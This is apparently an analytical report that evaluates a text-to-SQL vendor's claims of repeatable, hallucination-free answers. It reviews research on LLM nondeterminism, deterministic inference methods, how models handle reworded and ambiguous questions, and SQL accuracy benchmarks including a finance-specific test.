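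Like batching, reused calculations are a hidden input. Servers often save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of this reuse by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero, for 80 multi-step tasks in which a model called software tools. It reports that with reuse switched off, every token and its probability repeated exactly in all ten configurations. With reuse switched on, the Qwen2.5 7B model took a different path in 37.4% of tasks when its weights were stored at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when they were compressed to four bits. Restoring the saved calculations to the same state before each run eliminated the differences between repeated runs.

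Hardware can also change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs can alter a model's answers even under greedy decoding. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps, because an early rounding difference can change the steps that follow. Joshi and colleagues note that providers may also update a model without announcing it or changing its name. By the definition above, that counts as a new version rather than a failure of determinism, but a customer who doesn't know about the update cannot tell which has occurred.

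### Making language models repeatable

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time. This works, as the experiment with reuse switched off shows, but wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Researchers have developed three ways to keep batching and still get repeatable output.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these *batch-invariant kernels*, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The new kernels are slower, however. In a separate test on a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel cut the deterministic version's time to 42 seconds. The company had not put much effort into optimizing the code.

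LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon built on this work, announcing a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running LLMs. Gond and colleagues found that this mode reduced the text SGLang could produce per second by 24% to 36% on a large set of requests.

They also found a worse case. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

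Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking the text after generating it. If one token is already final and the model generates three more in the ordinary, fast way, LLM-42 then recalculates these positions in a batch of fixed size, where the order of addition never changes. If the first of the three new tokens matches and the second doesn't, LLM-42 keeps the first, replaces the second with the recalculated token, discards the third and continues from there. The user sees only tokens that have passed the check. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check. In the test where one of the 11 requests needed determinism, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary speed.

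CoRun, the system built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant so that ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order. It reads each new prompt on its own, then writes the answers in a batch with 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. CoRun was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant kernels, which reduced output by up to 74% in these tests. But padding wastes computation when a server has few requests. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places.

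The two teams disagree about LLM-42. Gond and colleagues found that it usually outperformed SGLang's deterministic mode, even when every request needed a repeatable answer. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels in that situation. The teams used different models and software, and each team's own system did best in its own tests, so the exact rankings deserve some caution. Both teams did get repeatable output from LLMs with a slowdown that many businesses could accept, though Zhao and colleagues checked CoRun's output on only 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most eight tokens per answer.

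Text-to-SQL also allows a much simpler solution. A product can save the query that an LLM writes the first time someone asks a question, then run the saved query whenever someone asks that question again. This would satisfy the claim that the same question gets the same query, even if the model's output varied, because the model would translate each question only once. The saved query would need replacing if the database's structure changed, and it would not help with a question that was worded differently.

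### The case for variation

Joshi and colleagues think the pursuit of determinism is a mistake because an LLM represents a range of possible answers, and showing only one hides useful information. Some reasoning methods have a model solve a problem several times and take the most common answer, which often works better than a single attempt. Repeated sampling can also reveal rare but dangerous outputs that a single greedy answer would never show.

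The column example shows why this might matter in finance. At a temperature of 1, some of ten attempts would probably use the trade date and others the settlement date, so the user could see that "in October" is ambiguous. With greedy decoding, every attempt would use the trade date, and the user would see no sign of the ambiguity.

This is a good argument against relying on a single greedy answer, but a weaker one against determinism. A system could generate ten answers with ten fixed seeds and report any disagreement, and its report would be the same each time. CoRun supports sampling with seeds for each request. A system can also check the probabilities that greedy decoding already calculates and ask the user for clarification when the top two are close. Chata's model for detecting ambiguous questions may do something similar.

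Joshi and colleagues agree that bit-for-bit identical outputs are valuable for debugging and some audits. For most other uses, they would accept a stable range of answers or a stable meaning. A stable meaning may be enough for a chatbot, but a finance team comparing two reports needs the figures to match.

### IBM's tests on financial tasks

The most relevant experiment for Chata's claim comes from IBM. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five language models on three tasks a bank might automate: translating plain-language questions into SQL, writing a short client message in a fixed format with a compulsory disclaimer, and answering questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase using passages that a search program had found.

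They ran every combination of model and task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched. The percentages below give the share of identical outputs, first at temperature zero and then at 0.2.

| Model | SQL | Questions on reports | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 |
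| Granite 3 8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 87.5 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 / 100 | 75.0 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 |
| Mistral Medium | 100 / 100 | 56.3 / 25.0 | 87.5 / 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 / 31.3 | 12.5 / 12.5 | 12.5 / 12.5 |

The number after most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters. At temperature zero, the two smallest models' outputs were fully consistent across runs, while the 120-billion-parameter model's were consistent in only two of 16 runs (12.5%). From this, Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that banks should use small models for regulated work and that large ones are unsuitable however they are configured.

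In the SQL column, by contrast, four of the five models wrote identical queries in every run, including Llama, which is ten times the size of Qwen. Only GPT-OSS-120B varied, and it was more consistent at the higher temperature (five runs out of 16 against two). A higher temperature should make output less consistent, and with so few runs the difference is probably due to chance.

Results from one model of 120 billion parameters can't show that size is the cause. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts from a model almost twice as large after changing the kernels. GPT-OSS-120B has two other features that could explain its results, though Khatchadourian and Franco tested neither explanation. It is a reasoning model, so it writes a lot of text before its answer. It is also a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and a rounding difference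 can switch a token to another sub-network. When Zhao and colleagues tested LLM-42, it had to discard 45% of the tokens written by a mixture-of-experts model, compared with 24% for an ordinary model of similar size.

SQL's strict grammar and short list of table and column names help explain why it was stable at a temperature of 0.2. In the column example, a lead of one point in the token scores gave `trade_date` a 99.3% chance at that temperature, and the leading token in SQL often has a much bigger lead. Free text offers many good ways to continue a sentence, which fits the lower scores for questions about the reports.

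The same example shows the weakness of a test with 16 runs. A model with a 99.3% chance of picking `trade_date` would pick it in all 16 runs about 90% of the time, and so would look perfectly consistent. Khatchadourian and Franco give a 95% confidence interval of 80.6% to 100% for each perfect score. A bank that runs thousands of queries a day would notice a failure rate far too small for this study to detect.

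The database also had only three tables (accounts, transactions and balances) and about 1,000 invented entries. A real bank's database can have hundreds of tables with similar column names, which would create more near-ties. The authors say they measured repeatability, not correctness.

Some details of the experiment are unclear. The paper describes fixed seeds, but a fixed seed should make sampling repeatable too, so either the seeds differed between runs or something else varied. The tables also list 18 conditions for Qwen, which at 16 runs each makes 288 runs, but a total of 480 allows only 96 per model. One of the two winning models, Granite, is IBM's own. These problems give little reason to doubt the basic SQL result, but the study is too small and too loosely documented to support its broad ranking of models by size. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the best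 available.

### Follow-up tests on agents

Later studies have looked at *agents*, systems in which a model takes several steps and calls other software. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested agents on investigating suspicious transactions and dealing with faulty data, with 50 invented cases for each task. For every suspicious transaction, Qwen2.5 7B made the same decision and called the same tools in the same order in all eight attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision across three attempts in 82% of those cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 44%.

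The small model passed the harder test, because more attempts give more chances to disagree. Khatchadourian shows that a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% will give matching answers in 73% of cases with three attempts, but in only 43% with eight. The comparison still isn't quite fair to Claude, because the software requested a temperature of zero from the local models but left Claude at its default setting. The software also filled in a standard decision whenever it couldn't find one in a model's output, which could make some models look more consistent than they were.

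An AI agent can reach the same decision each time but take different steps to get there. Given a record with a negative trade price, Claude Sonnet 4 chose to quarantine it in all three runs, but called the tool for escalating the problem to a person in only one. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) found the same gap in 570 further episodes. Decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time, but the full record of tool calls, with their inputs and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time.

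In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a ready-made research agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 18 financial questions seven times without changing anything. The agent met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria, depending on the run. For some companies, it read the report for the wrong year in some runs but not in others. Another language model marked the answers, and its repeated votes on the same answer almost always agreed, so most of the variation probably came from the agent. Some may have come from changes in the results of the agent's web searches.

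These results are relevant to Chata's plan to let other companies' AI agents call its system, but much less so to a tool that translates one question into one query. Even if AutoQL always returns the same figure for the same question, an agent could send it a different question on each run.

### Can generative models give identical answers?

Generative models can give identical answers, although the investors' case for Chata depends partly on the premise that they do not. LLMs have produced identical output in 1,000 runs out of 1,000, and open-source software for running them now includes a deterministic mode. For SQL in particular, four of the five models in IBM's test gave identical output every time without any special kernels.

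The premise is better supported for companies that reach an LLM through a provider's hosted service, as many do, because they can't control the batching, the reuse of earlier calculations or the timing of updates. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI lets customers set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" results. A bank that builds a text-to-SQL tool on such a service and doesn't save the queries may well get different totals for the same question.

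Chata may have a real advantage over that kind of tool. A company that runs its own small model and decides when to update it can easily make its output repeatable, and the claim of 100 percent consistency is plausible for a fixed version of the model. But determinism alone doesn't set Chata apart, because a rival can get the same repeatability by running an open model in deterministic mode or by saving queries.

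A bank could test Chata's claim of determinism during the three-month pilot. It would need to send the same questions thousands of times, at busy and quiet hours, and compare the text of the generated queries as well as the totals. It should also ask Chata for a written list of what has to stay fixed for the results to repeat, and for notice before each retraining.

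## Whether different wordings get the same answer

The word "consistent" covers two properties that are easy to confuse. *Repeatability* means that the same words get the same answer every time. *Consistency across wordings* means that two questions with the same meaning get the same answer even though the words differ. With f standing for the system, as before:

```
Repeatability:
  f(q, model, data) is the same every time someone asks q

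Consistency across wordings:
  f(q1, model, data) = f(q2, model, data)
  whenever q1 and q2 mean the same thing
```

Determinism guarantees that the same input gets the same answer, but two wordings of a question are different inputs and can get different answers. Suppose one person at the broker types "total amount of settled trades for Alder in October 2026" and a colleague who wants the same figure types "how much did Alder settle in October 2026". The verb "settle" could lead a model to use `settlement_date`. The first person would then get 750,000 and the second 850,000, and each would get the same figure every time they asked. A test that only repeated each question would not detect the discrepancy.

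Chata's promise is about "the same question", so its 100 percent consistency figure presumably refers to questions repeated in the same wording. Evidence about reworded questions has to come from other systems.

### Experiments with reworded questions

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 language models with deterministic decoding stayed consistent when questions were reworded. They had a model reword factual and mathematical questions and discarded any rewording that failed automatic checks for a changed meaning. In the worst case, a model gave conflicting results across the rewordings of 47% of the questions.

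Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones largely cancelled out. On one set of questions, the small model Qwen3 1.7B had the same overall accuracy whether the researchers counted its result for the original wording or its most common result across all the wordings, but those two results differed on 23% of the questions. Larger models were more consistent. All 13 models tested are now old.

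The text-to-SQL study *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth, 2025) started from 1,000 examples in Spider, a standard collection of questions with reference queries. For each reference query, a language model wrote ten new questions and then translated them back into SQL. The researchers checked how often the resulting queries returned the right answer.

| Model | Original wording | New wordings |
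|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% |

Some of this drop probably comes from rewordings that changed the meaning. One original question asked for each continent's ID, name and number of countries. The reworded version, "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?", doesn't ask for the ID, so a sensible query could leave it out and be marked wrong.

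*SPENCE* (2026) gives an example of how much the queries can differ. The question, from another standard collection called BIRD, is about the average number of schools that opened per month in Alameda County in 1980. Across the rewordings, one query averaged the opening dates, one divided a count of schools by 12.0, and another divided it by 12. The last two can give different answers because BIRD's database software drops the remainder when it divides one whole number by another.

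*SQLStructEval* (2026) compares the structure of the SQL queries that models generate from different wordings of the same question. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues took 200 Spider questions, checked the rewordings by hand, and had each model generate ten queries per wording to find the structure it used most often. At least one rewording changed that structure for 180 of the 200 questions with GPT-5-mini, but only 39 with Gemini 3 Pro.

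Those counts overstate the practical problem. Queries with different structures can return the same answer, as when one counts rows and another counts ID numbers. The researchers also used a temperature of 1 where they could and generated only one batch per wording, so if a model alternates between two structures, the more common one could change between wordings by chance. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two models.

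The closest comparison to AutoQL is the database system built by Vasu and Mangannavar, because it uses a fairly small model trained on generated question-query pairs for one schema. Its nine-billion-parameter model gave the same result in 744 of 791 paraphrase tests, or 94.1%. If AutoQL did equally well, about one rewording in 17 would still get a different result. Replacing words with synonyms did not hurt the model's performance, but it scored only 42.6% when the researchers deleted words from the questions. The hand-written patterns used for comparison reached 95.0% on the paraphrase tests despite being much less accurate overall, so a high consistency score is little evidence that the answers are right.

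A pilot in *QO-Bench* (2026) found almost no effect from rewording. GPT-5.5 rewrote 90 questions about dated events, changing the sentence structure but copying every date, name and stock symbol exactly. With the reworded questions, two systems found 0.7 and 2.7 percentage points more of the correct records, within the normal variation between runs. Perhaps rewording lowers accuracy most when it replaces the words that identify a column or a value. But the pilot's figures are averages, and Faghih and colleagues' results show that an average can stay stable even when many answers change.

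### Repeated attempts at similar questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of reliability at once on current models. Their 544 questions are easy for people and come in 136 groups of four close variants. They collected six answers to each question from each of 18 models, then calculated the chance that four answers to each variant in a group, 16 in all, would all be correct.

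The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires all 16 answers in a group to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of groups (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual scores are higher because the errors cluster on particular questions.

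Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes. Determinism alone would leave the first group wrong and make each question in the second group always right or always wrong, so it would not fix either half of the shortfall.

The 86% is not an estimate for text-to-SQL, because none of the questions involve databases. Of the questions, 58% include an image, and errors in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored 83% to 97%. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and some variants are not rewordings, because their correct answer differs from the original's. Still, the result shows why a bank shouldn't infer reliability from one attempt at each test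 question, even with the best models.

### One question with three totals

A paraphrase test assumes that the original question has one meaning, but many business questions have several. Suppose the broker's trades table also contains these rows:

| client | trade_date | settlement_date | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 2026-03-10 | 2026-03-11 | 100,000 | settled |
| Client A | 2026-03-17 | (none) | 50,000 | cancelled |
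| Client A | 2026-03-31 | 2026-04-01 | 30,000 | settled |

In April, someone asks for Client A's "total last month". At least three answers are reasonable:

| Meaning | Total |
|---|---|
| All trades agreed in March | 180,000 |
| Trades agreed in March, without the cancelled one | 130,000 |
| Trades settled in March | 100,000 |

A sales manager measuring client activity might want the first figure, while someone checking cash movements needs the third. A system that always returns 180,000 for the same wording is repeatable. If it also returns 180,000 for every rewording, it is consistent across wordings, but it still gives the person checking cash the wrong figure.

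The period can be ambiguous too. Bray, Green and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Question to Evidence* that "last week" may mean a calendar week or the past seven days. If "last month" meant the previous 30 days, someone asking on 15 April would miss the first trade and get 80,000 by trade date. Place names can also be ambiguous. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) attributes 44 cases in its error analysis to ambiguous questions, including one about "Fresno schools", where Fresno is both a city and a county.

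Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, measured how often models reveal such choices. One of their questions is about the average rental price of films per day. Suppose two films cost $6 each, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging the daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2, but dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental period of four days gives $1.50.

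Each of their 204 tests had three versions of a request. One left the calculation open, and each of the other two specified one method. The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to add queries for other valid readings. The four models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. When the request was open, they often gave only one reading even if they could compute both:

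| Model | Gave both readings, where it could compute both |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

The choice of reading can change an answer greatly. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a particular bank. The reference query counts an account again for each matching transaction and returns 2,260, but counting each account once gives 55. Xu and colleagues found 156 BIRD questions, about one in ten of those they examined, whose answers change under another reading of this kind.

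Generating several answers missed most of these ambiguities. In 55 of the tests, each model wrote five queries without explanations, and no model produced both readings in more than 14. When the prompt asked for assumptions and alternatives, a single response from Sonnet gave both readings in 34. This weakens Joshi and colleagues' argument that random variation helps users see uncertainty, at least for text-to-SQL, because a model can keep producing the same reading.

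### Asking the user, defining terms and suggesting questions

A system can ask what the user means, but that adds a step. Xu and colleagues tested an alternative that lists the possible readings, then answers each one separately, so the user sees all the results together. In a simulation, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. But the simulated users always recognised the reading they wanted, whereas real users may just take the first number. Showing several totals also doesn't suit an automatic alert, which compares one figure with a threshold.

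Another approach is to confirm the question before answering it. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a design that restates the question in ordinary language and runs a query only after the user agrees. The design is based on a system Wu led at Apple. Wu reports two years of use but gives no accuracy or usage figures. AutoQL shows its "Interpreted as" statement with the answer, so users have to notice a misreading afterwards. In either design, the restatement has to include the choice that matters. For example, "Total for Client A, March 2026" doesn't show whether the total includes the cancelled trade.

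AutoQL recommends other questions when it detects an ambiguity, but it also settles some ambiguities itself, which saves time when it settles them correctly. According to *FAQs*, "invoice" may mean different things to the accounting department and the warehouse, and a model works out the meaning from the context of the question.

When a recommended question replaces the user's own, it can lose part of the original request. Xu and colleagues found that models computed the intended reading correctly 80.7% of the time when the original request was kept intact and one clarifying clause was added. Two methods that rewrote the whole request scored 8.5 and 10.5 points lower, mostly because the rewrite lost another detail, such as a formula or a column. Anyone who accepts a recommended question in AutoQL should therefore check that it still contains every condition they typed.

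Written business definitions can remove many ambiguities before anyone asks a question. The broker could decide that "total" always excludes cancelled trades and goes by settlement date. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) lists similar rules, such as whether "last quarter" counts back from today or from the latest date in the data. Definitions also let a system detect some ambiguities by rule. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), the system treats "revenue" as ambiguous because the definitions contain two revenue metrics, so it doesn't need a model to notice the problem.

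How a system applies the definitions also matters. In the design that Bray and colleagues tested at the software company MasterControl, a language model identifies the user's request, and fixed rules then select a program that people wrote and checked in advance. The system gave exactly the expected result in all 110 test runs. But half of those runs skipped the language step, and the other half seem to have been five repeats of the same 11 questions, so the test provides little evidence about how the system handles rewording. Bray and colleagues also state that they guarantee repeatable results only after the system has accepted a meaning. The model could still assign different meanings to two phrasings of the same question.

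Chata's Logic Layer holds similar definitions, but the trained network could apply a rule to one wording and not to another. Definitions also cover only the choices that people foresaw when writing them. A rule about cancelled trades doesn't help with "Client A's largest trade" when two trades tie. Even so, agreed definitions are probably the most useful remedy for a finance team, which usually wants one meaning of "total" across all its reports. The system can then ask clarifying questions only about what the definitions leave open.

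Suggested questions instead reduce the number of wordings in use. If two colleagues accept the same suggestion from AutoQL's autocomplete, they submit identical words, so repeatability is enough to give them the same answer. This only helps people who accept the suggestion. The suggestion also has to be specific, because "total for Client A last month" is just as ambiguous when it comes from autocomplete.

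### When the same words get a new answer

Even a deterministic system with perfect definitions will sometimes give a different answer to an identical question because its data has changed. Suppose Client A's cancellation didn't reach the database until 2 April. The same query for the total of trades agreed in March, excluding cancellations, would return 180,000 on 1 April and 130,000 a day later. Both answers would be right for the data available. New data can also make a question ambiguous. If the broker takes on a client called Alder Capital, "Alder" will match two names instead of one.

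Retraining can change the query a question produces, since a correction to one question may alter the translation of another. Chata has not published how often this happens. A customer can check by keeping a list of important questions with their approved queries, rerunning the questions after each retraining, and reviewing every query that differs.

Changes to the schema have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues found that listing the tables or columns in a different order changed GPT-5-mini's usual query structure for 128 of 200 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's for 13. Those models read the schema along with each question. A model trained on one schema, like Chata's, may not be sensitive to the order in the same way, but it needs an update when the customer renames a column or splits a table.

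Bray and colleagues also include a user's access rights among the things that must stay fixed for an answer to repeat, because two people who can see different records may get different totals.

Finally, a company can redefine a term without changing its database. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) treats each redefinition as a new revision of the metric, separate from any change in the software's file format. If in July the broker stops counting cancelled trades, someone who asks in August for March's total could reasonably expect either 180,000 under the old definition or 130,000 under the new one. Comparing March with August requires the same definition for both months.

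## Whether the answers are correct

Suppose the broker has decided that a client's total for a month covers the trades agreed in that month, without the cancelled ones. Client A's total for March is then 130,000. A text-to-SQL tool translates the question like this:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM trades
WHERE client = 'Client A'
  AND trade_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND trade_date <  '2026-04-01';
```

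The query has no condition on `status`, so it includes the cancelled trade and returns 180,000. A deterministic tool will write the same query whenever someone asks this question, so the total will always be 50,000 too high. Two colleagues who compare their reports will see the same figure, which may make them trust it more. If the tool left out the condition only occasionally, the reports would sometimes disagree and somebody might look into it.

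Still, an error that repeats is easier to find, test for and fix. Suppose another tool leaves out the condition in one run out of ten. A tester who knows the right total and asks once has a 10% chance of seeing the mistake, and would need to ask 29 times for a 95% chance. With the deterministic tool, asking once is enough, and asking again after a correction shows whether it worked.

This is an advantage for Chata, but it depends on somebody knowing that the total should be 130,000. Most people ask the tool because they don't know the answer, so a wrong total that looks reasonable and never changes could go unnoticed for years.

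### Invented figures and wrong queries

According to Hemmadi, Cherniwchan claims that Chata's system doesn't guess or hallucinate. Whether that is true depends on which of two failures counts as a hallucination.

An LLM that answers without querying the database might invent a figure. For example, it might write that Client A traded 140,000 in March when no combination of rows gives that number. AutoQL shouldn't fail this way, because the database computes the total from stored records. But the same is true of any tool that runs a query and displays the result, including one that uses an LLM to write the SQL.

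The risk returns when a language model writes a summary of the results, because it can misquote them. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) examines a commercial system that writes such summaries. One of the system's automatic checks looks for numbers in the text that match nothing in the query results. A bank whose own AI agent calls AutoQL and describes the figures to a user would need a similar check.

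The other failure is a wrong query, which returns a real figure that answers a different question. In an illustrative case from Venkat and Anjali, someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the rows whose location column names the state. It runs without an error and correctly counts 2 such rows, but the true answer is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the first part of each site's identifier.

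Venkat and Anjali consider this the more important failure because models rarely invent the number itself. In *The Illusion of Chatting with your Data*, a report for the investment firm Activant, Watson (2026) uses "hallucinates" for the same failure, a query that looks flawless but returns the wrong data. In that sense, "no hallucinations" is a claim about accuracy, and the fact that a query runs on real data doesn't support it.

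Cherniwchan's claim is therefore reasonable for invented figures but unproven for wrong queries. His warning about lawsuits concerned a client acting on a wrong query, and the client's loss would be the same if a deterministic system had written that query.

### What the 87–95% figure measures

A system that can decline to answer needs at least two scores. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers. *Accuracy on answered questions* is the share of those answers that are right. Declining is called *abstention*, and the abstention rate is 100% minus coverage.

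```
coverage                       =  answered / asked
accuracy on answered questions =  right answers / answered
abstention rate                =  declined / asked
```

Here are three invented systems, each of which gets the same 1,000 questions:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 873 | 675 | 693 |
| Wrong answers | 27 | 225 | 7 |
| Declined | 100 | 100 | 300 |
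| Coverage | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 97% | 75% | 99% |

A and B have the same coverage, but B gives more than eight times as many wrong answers. A gives 180 more right answers than C and 20 more wrong ones, so A is better only if one wrong answer does less harm than nine right answers do good. A sales team might well accept that tradeoff, but someone preparing a regulatory report probably wouldn't.

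Chata's *FAQs* gives AutoQL an expected "query success rate" of 87–95%, which it defines as how often a question returns data. The figure doesn't show how often those answers are correct. Two systems could both return data for 90% of questions and differ in how many of their answers are right.

AutoQL declines to answer when its auxiliary models can't settle the user's meaning. According to the same page, it also returns nothing if it isn't confident that it has generated the best SQL statement or if the data isn't in the database. This is a sensible design, and declining is the correct response when the data is missing. But Chata doesn't explain how it measures confidence or how often AutoQL is confident and wrong. The word "expected" also leaves it unclear whether the range comes from customers' use or is a target.

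No independent accuracy test of AutoQL appears in Chata's documentation, the press coverage of the funding round or the note by Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov. The two analysts recommend the product to organizations that need "accurate, auditable answers" but report no measurements of its accuracy.

A customer could measure it during the pilot. Its analysts would write queries for real questions from staff, without looking at AutoQL's answers, and then compare the two. The questions should be new to Chata, because the company retrains the model on feedback from the pilot. The number of questions matters too. If AutoQL answers 30 without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 10%. After 300 without a mistake, the rate is probably below 1%. (If the rate were 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen only about 5% of the time.)

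### How accurate LLMs are at writing SQL

No test of AutoQL is available, so the nearest evidence comes from public tests of other systems. Benchmarks such as Spider and BIRD usually measure *execution accuracy*, which is how often the system's query returns the same data as a reference query. IBM's experiment on financial tasks measured only repeatability, so it isn't evidence of correctness.

**BIRD** is the most widely used of these tests. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes more than 12,751 question-query pairs about 95 databases in fields such as healthcare, education and blockchain. The databases keep the messy values of their original sources. Many questions come with a hint that supplies missing business knowledge, such as that a certain type of loan requires the account's owner. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on the test.

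Around the middle of 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported scores of 80.04% for Google's specialized system, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top leaderboard score had reached 82% by late August. It also gives scores in the mid-80s for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, but apparently on a corrected version of BIRD, so those scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard. Both models now have successors.

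Zhu and colleagues also trained a model that reached the human score. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, on 2,500 BIRD training examples that SQL experts had corrected, rewarding it for correct queries. Their technical report, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, gives the results on 498 corrected test examples. The model got 93.8% right when the experts had also corrected the questions and hints. When they had corrected only the reference queries, it got 91.4% right with a single attempt and 93.0% when it chose the most common result of 16 attempts. Of the remaining failures, 69% came from ambiguous questions. Most of the others came from a missing condition that the schema made necessary, such as one to exclude empty values. The query that counts Client A's cancelled trade is also missing a necessary condition.

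Training on the corrected examples raised the model's accuracy by five to seven percentage points, while training on the original BIRD set, which is almost four times as large, lowered it by about as much. The model had learned to reproduce the mistakes in the original queries. Chata trains its models on question-query pairs from a generator, so a wrong rule in the generator could teach a model to make the same mistake on every question the rule affects.

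XLANG Lab's **Spider 2.0** is closer to the databases of a large company. Its databases often have over 1,000 columns, and solutions to its problems can run to more than 100 lines of SQL. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 17.1% of an early version. By about May 2026, five systems had passed 80% on the leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions, and the best had reached 90.31%.

Those scores may be somewhat inflated. XLANG Lab has published the answers to all the questions so that developers can check their own systems, which also lets a team keep adjusting a system until it does well on those particular questions. A Qwen model that Zhu and colleagues trained only on corrected BIRD examples scored 55.58%, even though it took the most common result of 128 attempts. A bank whose database is unfamiliar to the system might get closer to that score than to 90%, unless it adapts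 the system.

### A test on financial databases

BIRD and Spider 2.0 cover many subjects, while *From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Gomes Coelho and colleagues, 2026) tests text-to-SQL on finance alone. The researchers work at Kensho Technologies, which runs a financial data retrieval service, and drew 359 questions from six months of queries to its production system. Experts wrote the reference SQL queries. One set of questions covers company accounts and market data, and the other covers transactions such as acquisitions and share buybacks.

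The difficulty comes from how the databases store data. A query about a country in BIRD can filter on `country = 'USA'`. In Kensho's tables, "total revenue" is item 28 and "annual" is period type 1, and neither number appears in the schema. Even a simple question, such as Nvidia's revenue from 2020 to 2025, takes six joins between tables. Kensho's queries average 5.6 joins, compared with 1.8 in BIRD. If a model uses the wrong item number for total revenue, the query still runs but returns a different financial measure for the right company and years.

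Sehanobish and colleagues compared their own system, FLINT, with seven published ones. All of them used Claude Opus 4.5.

| System | Accounts and markets | Transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with no examples | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with three examples | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Best of the seven published systems | 46.6% | 49.6% |
| FLINT, strict marking | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| FLINT, after a manual review | about 85% | about 76% |

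The manual review accepted answers that had the right values but one inessential column too many or too few. Over 99% of the queries from every system ran without an error, so nearly all the failures were plausible-looking tables of wrong data. In most of the failures by systems other than FLINT, the query contained a wrong code. All 117 of FLINT's failures under strict marking also came from queries that ran. Some used the wrong kind of share price, such as an adjusted closing price when the ordinary closing price was the right one.

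FLINT did better mainly because it looks up the codes for each question before writing any SQL. Without that step, its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on the first set and 32 on the second. It also uses a few dozen example queries and a set of rules that financial experts wrote for these databases, which takes one to three weeks of work per database.

The comparison favours FLINT because Kensho designed both the system and the test, and the published systems had no way to look up the codes. Claude Opus 4.5 is also about a year old. Even so, the result supports a central part of Chata's approach, collecting a customer's vocabulary and rules before anyone asks a question. It also suggests that this work doesn't remove all errors. After expert preparation and a generous review, FLINT got roughly one in six answers wrong on accounts and one in four on transactions.

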